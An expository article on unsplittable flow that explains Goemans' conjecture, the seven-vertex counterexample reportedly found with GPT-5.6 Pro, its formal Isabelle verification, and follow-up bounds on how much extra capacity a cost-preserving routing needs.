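# What the disproof of Goemans' conjecture changes for unsplittable flow and approximation algorithms

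## The routing problem, the 1999 theorem and Goemans' conjecture

Single-source unsplittable flow is a network optimization problem in which one source must supply several destinations through one-way links, sending each destination a given amount along a single path. Kleinberg (1996), in *Single-source unsplittable flow*, introduced it as a generalization of the older problem of deciding whether a network contains paths from one source to several endpoints, no two of which share a link. The problem applies to freight, where a carrier often cannot divide a shipment over several routes. Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode (2024), in *Integer and Unsplittable Multiflows in Series-Parallel Digraphs*, also mention optical networks, where dividing a data stream requires special equipment.

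Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1999), in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem*, proved that a planner can always convert a routing that splits deliveries into one that does not, without overloading any link by more than the largest single delivery. Goemans then conjectured that the conversion is always possible within the same limit without raising the total cost. In July 2026, Dmitry Rybin published a small network on which the conjecture fails, though the 1999 theorem still holds.

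### A depot, two roads and three shops

A depot supplies three shops, which have ordered 4, 3 and 3 tonnes. A valley road and a mountain road lead from the depot to a junction, and a short street leads from the junction to each shop. Each road can carry 5 tonnes a day. Transport costs 1 euro per tonne on the valley road and 3 euros on the mountain road. The streets are free and have no capacity limit.

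Formally, the depot is the source s, the shops are the terminals, and the size of the order at terminal t is its demand d_t. The largest demand, here 4, is d_max. Each road or street is an arc a with a capacity u(a) and a nonnegative cost per unit c(a).

If the depot may split orders, it can send 5 tonnes over each road. For instance, the first shop's 4 tonnes and 1 tonne of the second shop's order can go through the valley, and the rest over the mountain. This is a fractional flow x, where the load x(a) is the total amount travelling on arc a. The only conditions are that no load is negative and that inflow minus outflow equals demand at every vertex except the source (demand is zero at a junction). The cost is the sum of c(a)·x(a) over all arcs, which here is 5 + 15 = 20 euros.

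An unsplittable flow instead consists of one path P_t from s to t for every terminal t. Its load y(a) on arc a is the sum of the demands d_t of the terminals whose paths use a. With orders of 4, 3 and 3 tonnes, the load on the valley road can be 0, 3, 4, 6, 7 or 10 tonnes, but not 5. The two roads together have room for exactly 10 tonnes, so the valley road would have to carry exactly 5, and no unsplittable flow fits the capacities.

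### Why exact routing is hard

A dispatcher can check every case by hand for three shops, but nobody knows a fast method for many shops, even with only two roads. The two-road task is the Partition problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, an observation Dinitz and colleagues credit to Kleinberg. Partition is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would prove P = NP. Deciding whether an unsplittable flow within the capacities exists is therefore NP-hard too, even on a simple map.

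Adding costs introduces a second hard problem, Knapsack, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag of fixed size. Skutella (2002), in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem*, encoded it as an unsplittable flow problem with costs. Each item becomes a terminal whose demand is the item's size. The demand can take a zero-cost route through a shared arc, whose capacity is the size of the bag, or a direct route, where sending it costs the item's value. A minimum-cost unsplittable flow sends the most valuable selection that fits through the shared arc, and its cost is the total value of the items left out.

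If demands can be split, standard algorithms find a minimum-cost flow within the capacities in polynomial time. Such a flow, called fractional, exists exactly when, for every set of vertices that does not contain the source, the arcs entering the set have enough total capacity for the demand inside it. Every unsplittable flow is also a fractional flow, so an unsplittable flow within the capacities can exist only if a fractional one does, and the cheapest fractional flow costs no more than the cheapest unsplittable one.

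Algorithms therefore solve the fractional problem first and then round, picking one path per terminal while staying close to x. The rounding step can ignore capacities. *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* (Swamy, Traub and colleagues, 2025) explains that x(a) is at most u(a), so any bound on how far the new load exceeds x(a) also bounds how far it exceeds the capacity. From here on, the comparison is always with x.

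### The theorem and the conjecture

The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem concerns loads only. For every fractional flow x there is an unsplittable flow with loads y such that

y(a) ≤ x(a) + d_max for every arc a,

and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one. (The 1999 paper has the slightly sharper "less than"; later authors mostly write "at most".) Dinitz and colleagues also constructed instances in which every unsplittable flow exceeds some capacity by an amount arbitrarily close to d_max, so no smaller multiple of d_max would do in general.

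In the delivery example each road may now carry up to 5 + 4 = 9 tonnes. That leaves four possible pairs of loads:

| Valley road (tonnes) | Mountain road (tonnes) | Cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 7 | 24 |

All four satisfy the theorem, although two of them cost more than the 20 euros of the split routing. Goemans' conjecture would exclude those two. It reads: for every fractional flow x and every choice of nonnegative costs c, there is an unsplittable flow with

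y(a) ≤ x(a) + d_max for every arc a, and

Σ c(a)·y(a) ≤ Σ c(a)·x(a), summed over all arcs.

An unsplittable flow that satisfies the second line is cost-preserving. In the example, the flows in the first two rows of the table qualify, so the conjecture holds there.

Each line can be satisfied on its own. The theorem guarantees the first. Sending every order along its cheapest path satisfies the second, because x cannot route any part of an order more cheaply. But this sends all 10 tonnes through the valley, at a cost of 10 euros, and exceeds the road's limit of 9 tonnes. The conjecture is that both lines can be satisfied at once. The algorithm used to prove the theorem does not guarantee this. Skutella gave an instance where the fractional flow costs 2ε, for arbitrarily small ε, while the algorithm returns an unsplittable flow that costs at least 1.

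It was still reasonable to believe the conjecture, because both lines hold together when all demands equal 1. This follows from a classical fact, which Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues recall, that x is an average of whole-number flows, each of which rounds every x(a) up or down to a neighbouring integer. At least one of these flows costs no more than x, and with unit demands it breaks up into one path per terminal. This last step can fail when demands are unequal. In the example, the loads of 5 and 5 are already whole numbers, but no assignment of shops to roads produces them.

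The conjecture came from Goemans, not from Dinitz and Garg. Skutella reported it in the closing remarks of the 2002 paper as a personal communication from Goemans in January 2000, and thanked Goemans for motivating the research by pointing it out. According to *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Salazar and Skutella gave the same date in 2009. Press reports have merged the conjecture and the 1999 theorem under one name. In *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*, written for HuffPost Greece, Nikitas (2026) calls the refuted statement the "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans" conjecture, and Rybin also used that name in the first prompt. Readers could easily conclude from it that the 1999 theorem has been disproved.

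Versions of the conjecture also differ on whether a polynomial-time algorithm must be able to find the unsplittable flow. Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen (2023), in *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs*, include this requirement, whereas Ge and colleagues ask only that the flow exist. Rybin's network disproves both versions because no such flow exists in it.

### Why the network may be acyclic

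Proofs about the conjecture usually start with the assumption that the network is acyclic, meaning that no sequence of arcs leads from a vertex back to itself. This loses no generality, because flow around cycles can be removed. If x sends a positive amount along every arc of a directed cycle, we can subtract the smallest load on the cycle from each of its arcs. Every vertex on the cycle loses as much inflow as outflow, so all terminals still receive their demands. No load increases, the total cost doesn't increase because costs are nonnegative, and at least one arc becomes empty. Repeating this until no such cycle is left, then deleting the empty arcs, gives an acyclic network.

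The result is a flow x′ on an acyclic network with x′(a) ≤ x(a) on every arc a. If an unsplittable flow exceeds x′ by at most d_max on any arc and costs no more than x′, then it also exceeds x by at most d_max on any arc and costs no more than x. This argument relies on the conjecture bounding the loads only from above. Morell and Skutella later proposed conjectures that also bound the loads from below, so they had to assume that the network is acyclic.

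### The conjecture as a statement about averages

Goemans' conjecture has an equivalent form in which no costs appear. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues state it this way and refer for the equivalence to Martens, Salazar and Skutella (2007), in *Convex Combinations of Single Source Unsplittable Flows*. On an acyclic network, the claim is that every fractional flow x is a convex combination of unsplittable flows y₁, …, y_k that each respect the load bound:

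x = λ₁y₁ + … + λ_k y_k, where the weights λ_j are nonnegative and add up to 1, and y_j(a) ≤ x(a) + d_max for every j and every arc a.

In the example, the split routing with loads (5, 5) is half of (7, 3) plus half of (3, 7). These weights can also be read as probabilities. If a dispatcher chooses between these two routings each morning by tossing a fair coin, each road carries 5 tonnes on average and never more than 9, and no order is split.

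One direction of the equivalence follows by averaging. If x is such a combination, then for any costs c, the cost of x is the weighted average of the costs of the y_j, so at least one y_j costs no more than x. In the example, 20 euros is the average of 16 and 24, and the routing that costs 16 euros is cost-preserving.

The other direction uses a separating hyperplane. Fix x and consider the unsplittable flows that respect the load bound. There are finitely many, so their convex combinations form a polytope, a bounded solid with flat faces. Suppose x lies outside it. Then some hyperplane separates x from the polytope: there are numbers w(a), one per arc, such that

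Σ w(a)·x(a) < Σ w(a)·y(a)

for every unsplittable flow y that respects the load bound. If the w(a) were costs, x would be strictly cheaper than all of these flows and the conjecture would be false for x. The one obstacle is that some w(a) may be negative.

Because the graph is acyclic, every w(a) can be made nonnegative while preserving the strict inequality. The vertices can be numbered so that every arc leads from a lower number to a higher one. Suppose we add to each w(a) a surcharge of M times the difference between the numbers at the two ends of the arc. Along any path from s to t, these differences add up to the number of t minus the number of s. The total surcharge is therefore the same for every flow that meets the demands, split or not, so the strict inequality still holds. Each difference is at least 1, so a large enough M makes all the adjusted values nonnegative. With these values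 as costs, no unsplittable flow within the load bound is cost-preserving. So if the conjecture holds for x under all nonnegative costs, x must lie in the polytope.

A counterexample therefore needs only a network, demands and a flow x that lies outside the polytope, because the separating hyperplane then gives suitable costs. Ge and colleagues use a similar approach to explain why Rybin's example works and to produce others, but they build their polytope from the permitted combinations of routes rather than from the loads.

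### The announcement of 22 July 2026

Rybin, an AI researcher, announced the counterexample in a post on X on 22 July 2026. It has seven vertices, nine arcs and three terminals. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Pro found it in response to four prompts, which Ge and colleagues reprint. The first asked for a counterexample to the general, non-planar case. The other three told the model to keep going and not to settle for partial results, without supplying any mathematics. PCWPlus' *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést* reports that the prompts totalled 58 words and that the model thought for about five and a half hours. The instance is small enough to verify by hand. *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry also dated 22 July, verifies it in Isabelle, a program that checks every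 step of a formal proof.

Had the conjecture been true, a carrier could have kept every shipment whole without spending more than it would by splitting them, though it might have needed extra capacity on each link. With a polynomial-time algorithm for the rounding, one could have computed the cheapest fractional flow within the capacities and converted it to an unsplittable one. The result would cost no more than the best unsplittable routing that obeys the capacities, and would overload no arc by more than d_max. If every demand also fits through every arc, the load on each arc would then be at most twice its capacity. Approximation results are stated as a (congestion, cost) guarantee (β, γ), which means that loads are at most β times capacity and cost is at most γ times the optimum. The conjecture would have given (2, 1), where Skutella had proved (3, 1).

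## The seven-vertex counterexample

Rybin's network has a source s, three junctions u, v and w, and three terminals t₁, t₂ and t₃. A path runs from s through u and v to w, with an arc from v to t₁ and arcs from w to t₂ and t₃. All of these arcs have zero cost. Three more arcs, (s,t₁), (s,t₂) and (u,t₃), cost 2, 3 and 2 per unit of flow. The terminals' demands are 15, 10 and 15, so d_max = 15.

Each terminal therefore has exactly two paths, a cheap path that costs nothing and an expensive path. The fractional flow x splits every demand between the two:

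| Terminal | Demand | Cheap path | Flow on it | Expensive path | Flow on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 15 | s → u → v → t₁ | 5 | s → t₁ | 10 |
| t₂ | 10 | s → u → v → w → t₂ | 4 | s → t₂ | 6 |
| t₃ | 15 | s → u → v → w → t₃ | 5 | s → u → t₃ | 10 |

Adding up the path flows gives the load on each arc. The busiest is (s,u), because both of t₃'s paths begin with it. It carries 5 units for t₁, 4 for t₂ and all 15 for t₃. Ge and colleagues list the nine loads, from which the limits and the cost follow:

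| Arc | Load x(a) | Limit x(a) + 15 | Cost per unit | Cost of x on this arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s,u) | 24 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| (u,v) | 14 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| (v,w) | 9 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| (v,t₁) | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| (w,t₂) | 4 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| (w,t₃) | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| (s,t₁) | 10 | 25 | 2 | 20 |
| (s,t₂) | 6 | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| (u,t₃) | 10 | 25 | 2 | 20 |

The total cost is 58. If Goemans' conjecture were true, some unsplittable flow would stay within all nine limits and cost at most 58.

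### The eight routings

Each of the three terminals has two paths, so there are eight unsplittable flows. Sending any terminal's whole demand along its expensive path costs 30 (15 · 2, 10 · 3 and 15 · 2), and the cheap path costs nothing. A routing therefore costs 0, 30, 60 or 90, depending on how many expensive paths it uses, so any routing that costs at most 58 uses at least two cheap paths.

The six arcs that end at a terminal can never exceed their limits, since each carries at most one demand and no demand is larger than 15. That leaves the three trunk arcs. If t₁ and t₂ both take their cheap paths, they put 25 units on (s,u). Terminal t₃ adds its 15 whichever path it takes, which makes 40 against a limit of 39. If t₁ and t₃ take theirs, (u,v) carries 30 against a limit of 29. If t₂ and t₃ do, (v,w) carries 25 against a limit of 24. So no permitted routing uses two cheap paths. The full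 list is:

| Terminals on cheap paths | Load on (s,u), limit 39 | Load on (u,v), limit 29 | Load on (v,w), limit 24 | Cost | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 | yes |
| t₁ | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 | yes |
| t₂ | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 | yes |
| t₃ | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | yes |
| t₁, t₂ | **40** | 25 | 10 | 30 | no |
| t₁, t₃ | 30 | **30** | 15 | 30 | no |
| t₂, t₃ | 25 | 25 | **25** | 30 | no |
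| t₁, t₂, t₃ | **40** | **40** | **25** | 0 | no |

The four permitted routings cost 60 or 90, and the fractional flow costs 58. That disproves the conjecture.

The all-expensive routing exceeds x by at most 5 units on any arc, well within the bound of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem, which doesn't limit cost. Sending only t₂ along its cheap path lowers the cost to 60 and raises the largest excess to 6 units, on (w,t₂). Increasing the allowed excess from 6 to 15 units doesn't lower the minimum cost any further.

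Five days after the announcement, Afrasyab (2026) confirmed the result in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, using a program that works in exact fractions. The program derives the six paths from the list of arcs and then tests all eight routings. Afrasyab also notes that the network is planar, meaning one can draw it without any arcs crossing.

### Three options that exclude one another

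No two of the three cheap paths can be used together. If we draw a point for each cheap path and join two points whenever their paths cannot both be used, we get a triangle. A set of points with no two joined is called a stable set, and Afrasyab describes the permitted routings as corresponding to the stable sets of this triangle, each of which contains at most one point.

A fractional flow can take a share of each option. Here x sends 5/15 of t₁'s demand, 4/10 of t₂'s and 5/15 of t₃'s along the cheap paths, and

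1/3 + 2/5 + 1/3 = 16/15.

Routing every demand on its expensive path costs 90, and each demand moved entirely to its cheap path saves 30. A permitted routing can save at most 30, so it costs at least 60. The fractions that x sends along cheap paths add up to 16/15, so x saves 30 · 16/15 = 32 and costs 58.

The counterexample needs all three conflicts. Any two of the shares add up to at most 11/15, so if only t₁ and t₂ conflicted, a dispatcher could send t₁ by its cheap route on a third of all days and t₂ on two fifths, never both on the same day, and match their shares on average. When all three terminals conflict with one another, only one can use its cheap route on any given day, so the shares can total at most 1, but they total 16/15.

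The layout of the trunk matters because a different arc rules out each pair. Ge and colleagues point out that the choices for t₁ and t₂ affect the load on (s,u), those for t₂ and t₃ affect the load on (v,w), and all three affect the load on (u,v). Arc (u,v) could not rule out every pair alone. To exclude t₁ and t₂, which together put 25 units on it, its limit would have to be below 25, so x could send fewer than 10 units along it. Each of those units is at most a tenth of some terminal's demand, so the three shares would total less than 1 and the flow would no longer use more than one whole option.

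Load limits can enforce patterns other than triangles. Afrasyab constructs acyclic networks that enforce any finite list of forbidden combinations, provided each option is allowed on its own. The next section covers the general conditions under which such conflicts disprove the conjecture.

### The counterexample without costs

In the equivalent form that Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues use, the conjecture is that x is a convex combination of permitted unsplittable flows. Rybin's instance violates this too, and we can write down the separating hyperplane explicitly. For any flow y that meets the demands, let

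N(y) = y(v,t₁)/15 + y(w,t₂)/10 + y(w,t₃)/15.

The three arcs in this formula are the last arcs of the cheap paths, so for an unsplittable flow y, N(y) is the number of cheap paths used. N is at most 1 for each of the four permitted routings, and therefore for every average of them. But N(x) = 16/15, so x is not such an average.

This inequality also gives the costs. Terminal t₁ receives 15 units in total, so y(v,t₁) = 15 − y(s,t₁), and the same substitution works for the other two terminals. The condition N(y) ≤ 1 then becomes

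y(s,t₁)/15 + y(s,t₂)/10 + y(u,t₃)/15 ≥ 2.

Multiplying by 30 gives

2·y(s,t₁) + 3·y(s,t₂) + 2·y(u,t₃) ≥ 60.

The left-hand side is the cost of y in Rybin's instance, and it equals 58 for x. The unit costs 2, 3 and 2 are therefore the coefficients of a hyperplane that separates x from the permitted routings. They are nonnegative, so this instance does not need the surcharge from the general argument.

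### How narrow the failure is

Each forbidden pair of low-cost paths exceeds x by exactly 16 units on the arc that blocks it (40 − 24, 30 − 14 and 25 − 9). Raising the allowance from 15 to 16 therefore permits all three pairs, and the minimum cost of a permitted routing falls from 60 to 30, below x's cost of 58.

In terms of the violation constant, the smallest multiple of d_max that always leaves room for a cost-preserving routing, this instance rules out only values below 16/15, or about 1.07. Other instances force larger violations. (That 16/15 is also the sum of the three shares is a coincidence of these numbers.)

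With an allowance of 16, x becomes an average of permitted routings again. One choice of weights is:

| Terminals on cheap paths | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| t₁, t₂ | 1/15 | 30 |
| t₁ | 4/15 | 60 |
| t₂ | 5/15 | 60 |
| t₃ | 5/15 | 60 |

The weighted average cost is 2 + 56 = 58, as it should be. A routing drawn at random with these weights needs the sixteenth unit with probability 1/15, and only on (s,u).

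Suppose x sends b units of t₂'s demand along the cheap path instead of 4, and everything else stays the same. The counterexample works only when b is strictly between 3⅓ and 5, and it works for every value in that range. The shares add up to more than 1 only if b is greater than 3⅓. At b = 5, the limits on the three trunk arcs reach 40, 30 and 25, and all three conflicts disappear.

### The Isabelle proof

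The formal verification by Ramos and colleagues is one file, *Dinitz_Garg_Goemans_Counterexample*. It begins with a general model of a routing problem, with a finite set of customers, a finite set of routes, arcs with capacities and costs, and a record of which arcs each route uses.

A counterexample modeled as a list of routes can fail if the list is incomplete, because a missing path might avoid the overloaded arcs at no cost. Ge and colleagues report that early in its search, GPT-5.6 Pro designed small modules that each enforced one conflict, then tried to join them. The shared arcs created extra paths from the source to the terminals, and the apparent counterexamples failed once these were counted.

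The file therefore defines the graph separately by giving the start and end of each of the nine arcs. It then proves that every sequence of consecutive arcs from the source to a terminal is one of the two routes listed for that terminal.

The file then sets the capacity of every arc equal to its load under x. This makes the result apply equally to limits stated in terms of capacity. It also means that x is the only fractional flow that fits, because the two arcs entering each terminal have just enough capacity for its demand. Isabelle checks that x meets the demands within these capacities and costs 58. It goes on to prove that

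- every unsplittable flow with load at most x(a) + 15 on each arc uses at least two expensive paths;
- the cost of any unsplittable flow is 30 times the number of expensive paths, so these flows cost at least 60;
- consequently, no unsplittable flow satisfies both the load bound and the cost bound.

The last statement also covers the 1999 paper's version, which requires loads strictly below x(a) + 15, because any flow that satisfies this strict bound also satisfies the weaker one.

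The theorem about Rybin's particular instance refutes Goemans' conjecture when combined with the proof that the instance's routes are exactly the paths of a directed graph. Two closing corollaries state that the conjecture is false in general form, but they would not be enough on their own. They establish only that some instance with three customers, two route labels and nine arcs has no suitable rounding. The model allows any record of which routes use which arcs, including records that come from no network, and an instance of that kind could prove the corollaries without refuting Goemans' conjecture.

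Ramos and colleagues wrote the proofs with AI assistance, and Isabelle checked them. A reader who trusts Isabelle does not have to trust the AI or recheck the arithmetic, but still has to check that the definitions match the conjecture.

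## How much extra capacity a cost-preserving routing needs

Goemans' conjecture allows each arc an excess of d_max. The violation constant α is the smallest number for which an excess of α·d_max would always permit a cost-preserving routing. Rybin's instance shows that α is at least 16/15, and a better choice of numbers on the same network raises this lower bound to 9/8. No upper bound is known for general networks, so there may be no constant that works.

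### When Rybin's network fails

Suppose we keep Rybin's seven vertices and nine arcs but let the demands d₁, d₂ and d₃ vary. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the amounts that x sends along the cheap paths to t₁, t₂ and t₃. Ge and colleagues proved that the conjecture fails for x, under some choice of nonnegative costs, exactly when four inequalities hold:

- d₁ + d₂ > f₁ + f₂ + d_max (conflict on arc (s,u))
- d₁ + d₃ > f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + d_max (conflict on arc (u,v))
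- d₂ + d₃ > f₂ + f₃ + d_max (conflict on arc (v,w))
- f₁/d₁ + f₂/d₂ + f₃/d₃ > 1 (the cheap shares add up to more than one whole option)

The first inequality omits terminal t₃ because both of t₃'s paths use (s,u), so d₃ would appear on both sides and cancel. With Rybin's numbers, the inequalities are 25 > 24, 30 > 29, 25 > 24 and 16/15 > 1.

If the four inequalities hold, a permitted routing can use at most one cheap path, and when all three expensive paths cost the same, x is cheaper than any permitted routing. The harder half of the proof shows that if a flow violates even one of the inequalities, then for any costs, some permitted routing costs no more than the flow.

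That half begins with the observation that if two cheap paths conflict, their shares add up to less than 1. Write p_i = f_i/d_i for the shares, and suppose the cheap paths to t_i and t_j conflict, with d_i ≥ d_j. Then

(p_i + p_j)·d_j ≤ f_i + f_j < d_i + d_j − d_max ≤ d_j,

and dividing by d_j gives the result.

Now suppose that only two pairs conflict, so that one terminal belongs to both. A dispatcher can send that terminal's demand by the cheap path on a fraction of days equal to its share. The remaining days have room for the cheap days of each of the other two terminals, which may overlap because those two don't conflict with each other. The case with only one conflicting pair is easier.

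If no two cheap paths conflict, only the routing that uses all three can break a limit, and only on (u,v). If it does, the amounts that x sends along expensive paths total more than d_max. Since no demand exceeds d_max, the expensive shares total more than 1 and the cheap shares total less than 2. The dispatcher can then match the shares without ever using all three cheap paths on one day. If all eight routings are permitted, the dispatcher can choose for each terminal independently. In all these cases x is an average of permitted routings, so at least one of them costs no more than x.

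Rybin put positive costs only on the arcs (s,t₁), (s,t₂) and (u,t₃). Ge and colleagues proved that if a flow on this network fails under some nonnegative costs, it also fails under costs of this kind. Deleting the three arcs leaves a tree with one path to each terminal, so there is nothing to round. Ge and colleagues then added shortcuts back, at most one per terminal, each entering the terminal from a vertex further up its path. One or two shortcuts never produce a counterexample, and of the 18 ways to place three, only Rybin's placement and its copy with t₂ and t₃ exchanged can produce one.

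Eliminating the flows from the four inequalities leaves a condition on demands. The smallest demand must belong to t₂. Let ρ be the smallest demand divided by the largest, and σ the remaining demand divided by the largest. Some flow fails exactly when

1/2 < ρ < 1 and σ > ρ²/(3ρ − ρ² − 1).

If t₁ and t₃ have equal demands, then σ = 1 and the second condition holds for every ρ between 1/2 and 1. In general, the right-hand side is at least 4/5, with equality at ρ = 2/3, so the two larger demands must differ by less than a fifth. A counterexample on this network therefore needs demands that are similar in size but not all equal.

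Even someone who had the right network would be unlikely to find a counterexample by choosing numbers at random. Ge and colleagues computed that only about one in 1.2 million combinations of demands, flows and costs gives one, measured by volume after rescaling. The exact figure depends on the choice of coordinates.

### From 16/15 to 9/8

Lowering f₂ from Rybin's value of 4, with everything else unchanged, reduces the load on all three trunk arcs under x, so each pair of cheap paths exceeds x by more, up to almost 16⅔ units. But it also lowers the total of the shares, and the counterexample disappears when that total reaches 1, at f₂ = 3⅓. Changing the demands as well allows a slightly larger excess.

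Ge and colleagues keep the allowance at d_max. Their four inequalities stay exact if we replace d_max by α·d_max for any α ≥ 1, since the proof works whenever the allowance is at least as large as every demand. Below, we look for the largest α at which the network still fails. This calculation builds on their maximization but is not in their paper.

Take d_max as the unit, so that the largest demand is 1. Any flow that fails with an allowance of α ≥ 1 also fails with an allowance of 1, so the condition on demands applies, and d₂ = ρ is the smallest demand and lies between 1/2 and 1. Suppose first that d₁ = d₃ = 1. The three load inequalities become

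f₁ + f₂ < 1 + ρ − α,

f₁ + f₂ + f₃ < 2 − α,

f₂ + f₃ < 1 + ρ − α.

Multiply the top and bottom lines by 1/ρ − 1 and the middle line by 2 − 1/ρ, then add. None of the multipliers is negative, and the left-hand side becomes the total of the shares:

f₁ + f₂/ρ + f₃ < 4 − 2ρ − α/ρ.

For the network to fail, this total must exceed 1. So 4 − 2ρ − α/ρ must exceed 1 too, which rearranges to

α < 3ρ − 2ρ² = 9/8 − 2(ρ − 3/4)².

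Hence α stays below 9/8 for every ρ. If one of the outer demands is smaller, say d₃ = σ < 1, the multipliers 1/ρ − 1/σ, 1 + 1/σ − 1/ρ and 1/ρ − 1 (from top to bottom) give the bound 4 − ρ − ρ/σ − α/ρ on the total. This is lower than the bound for equal outer demands, so making them unequal only weakens the counterexample.

The bound of 9/8 is also the best possible for this network. When ρ = 3/4, f₁ = f₃ = 1/4 and f₂ is slightly above 3/8, the demands are in the ratio 4:3:4 and the cheap shares are 1/4, just over 1/2, and 1/4. These shares total just over 1, and routing on any two of the cheap paths exceeds x by just under 9/8.

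For a version in whole numbers, let the demands be 80, 60 and 80 and the cheap flows 20, 31 and 20. The shares total 1/4 + 31/60 + 1/4 = 61/60. Using two cheap paths leads to these loads:

| Terminals on cheap paths | Arc with the largest excess | Load under x | Load when unsplit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁, t₂ | (s,u) | 131 | 220 | 89 |
| t₁, t₃ | (u,v) | 71 | 160 | 89 |
| t₂, t₃ | (v,w) | 51 | 140 | 89 |

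Using all three cheap paths gives an excess of 149 on (u,v). If the expensive arcs to t₁, t₂ and t₃ cost 3, 4 and 3 per unit, then routing any one demand on its expensive path costs 240, and the fractional flow costs 60·3 + 29·4 + 60·3 = 476. Two expensive paths would cost 480, so a cost-preserving routing must use at least two cheap paths and overload some arc by at least 89 units, or 1.1125·d_max. An allowance of 1.1·d_max, or 88 units, is therefore not enough. Reducing the middle flow from 31 to 30.1 raises the forced excess to 89.9, and the excess approaches 90, or 9/8·d_max, as that flow approaches 30.

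Ge and colleagues give six more integer counterexamples on this network, and one comes close to the limit. Its demands are 9, 7 and 9, its cheap flows are 2, 4 and 2, and its unit costs are 7, 9 and 7. The fractional flow costs 125, and the cheapest permitted routing costs 126. Every pair of cheap paths exceeds x by 10 units, so the instance forces an excess of 10/9 d_max, or about 1.111 d_max.

### Paying more instead of adding capacity

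In Rybin's instance, a planner who can't exceed the original allowance of d_max has to accept a higher cost. The cheapest permitted routing costs 60 instead of 58, about 3.4 percent more. The same inequality shows how large the increase can get on this network.

Let each expensive path cost K. When all three pairs conflict, the cheapest permitted routing uses two expensive paths and costs 2K, while x costs K times (3 minus the total of the shares). At α = 1 that total is less than 4 − 2ρ − 1/ρ. The sum 2ρ + 1/ρ is smallest at ρ = 1/√2, where it equals 2√2. So the total of the shares stays below 4 − 2√2 ≈ 1.172, and the ratio of the two costs stays below

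2/(2√2 − 1) ≈ 1.094.

Demands of 1000, 700 and 1000 with cheap flows of 300, 399 and 300 come close. Each of the three load inequalities holds by one unit, and the shares total 1.17. With unit costs of 7, 10 and 7, the fractional flow costs 12,810 and the cheapest permitted routing costs 14,000, which is 9.3 percent more.

Unequal path costs cannot widen the gap. For fixed shares, we can scale the costs so that the highest expensive-path cost is 1. The ratio is then a quotient of two linear functions of the other two costs, so it is largest when each is 0 or 1. If at least one is 0, at most two terminals affect the cost. Any two conflicting shares add up to less than 1, so x no longer has an advantage.

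For any allowance α between 1 and 9/8, the same reasoning shows that the cost ratio is at most 2/(2√(2α) − 1). The cost can therefore increase by at most about 5.4 percent at α = 1.05, and not at all at α = 9/8. So on this network, extra capacity of d_max/8 is always enough to remove the extra cost.

### Larger networks with other conflicts

The limit of 9/8 applies to one network, and a larger network might require more capacity. To find other counterexamples, Ge and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Pro their analysis and asked it to build new networks the same way, starting with a tree and adding one shortcut per terminal. The first result had four terminals but still contained Rybin's network. They then prohibited networks that contained Rybin's and got a different one.

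The new network has a trunk s → u → v → w → x and four terminals with demands 13, 12, 10 and 13. Terminal t₄ cannot use its cheap path together with t₁ or t₃. The conflicts do not form a triangle, because t₁ and t₃ can use their cheap paths together, but t₁, t₂ and t₃ cannot all do so at once. At most two of the four terminals can therefore use cheap paths. The fractional flow sends 3/13, 11/12, 7/10 and 2/13 of the respective demands along cheap paths, and these shares add up to 1561/780, just over 2. The fractional flow costs 1,559, and the cheapest permitted routing costs 1,560. The new network cannot contain Rybin's network, because Rybin's source has three outgoing arcs and the new source has only two.

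The model ran a broader search over trees with three to five terminals and at most twelve vertices. There are 10,045 ways to choose such a tree and the starting points of its shortcuts, counting equivalent choices once. The conflicts depend only on which terminals' choices affect the load on each arc of the tree, which leaves 572 patterns. Two networks with the same pattern have the same load inequalities, so demands and flows that work for one also work for the other.

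The search found counterexamples for 326 patterns, which account for 2,535 of the 10,045 choices and 94 tree shapes. Three of these shapes have three terminals, 24 have four and 67 have five. In every case, the load limits allow at most some number r of terminals to use cheap paths, and the shares in x add up to more than r. A separate program rechecked all 77,584 routings in exact arithmetic. The list of trees is complete within the stated limits, but the search for demands and flows was not exhaustive, so more shapes may have counterexamples.

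None of this raises the lower bound. The four-terminal network without a triangle stops being a counterexample once the allowance grows from 13 to 14 units, so it forces an allowance of only 14/13 (about 1.08) times d_max. None of the instances that Ge and colleagues print in full forces more than 10/9 times d_max. But they searched for any failure at an allowance of d_max rather than the largest violation, so their results give little evidence of how much a larger network could force.

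### Why complicated conflicts are not enough

Afrasyab showed how to enforce any list of forbidden combinations that leaves each option allowed on its own, so one could try to force a larger excess with more elaborate conflicts.

In Afrasyab's construction, each option has its own terminal, with a direct arc of positive cost and a private chain of zero-cost arcs. The chain contains one special arc for each forbidden combination that includes the option. Each forbidden combination also has an auxiliary terminal. Every path to that terminal crosses one of the combination's special arcs, on the chain of one of its options, just before the path ends.

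All demands are 1. The fractional flow x sends a quarter of each option's demand along its chain and divides each auxiliary demand equally among the members of its combination. If a combination has m members, each of its special arcs therefore carries 1/4 + 1/m. If all m members use their chains, the auxiliary demand has to share a special arc with one of them, which puts 2 units on that arc. The limit is 1/4 + 1/m + 1, at most 7/4, so no permitted routing sends all m members along their chains. If at least one member takes its direct arc, the auxiliary demand can use the special arc on that member's chain. The network grows only in proportion to the number of options plus the total length of the list.

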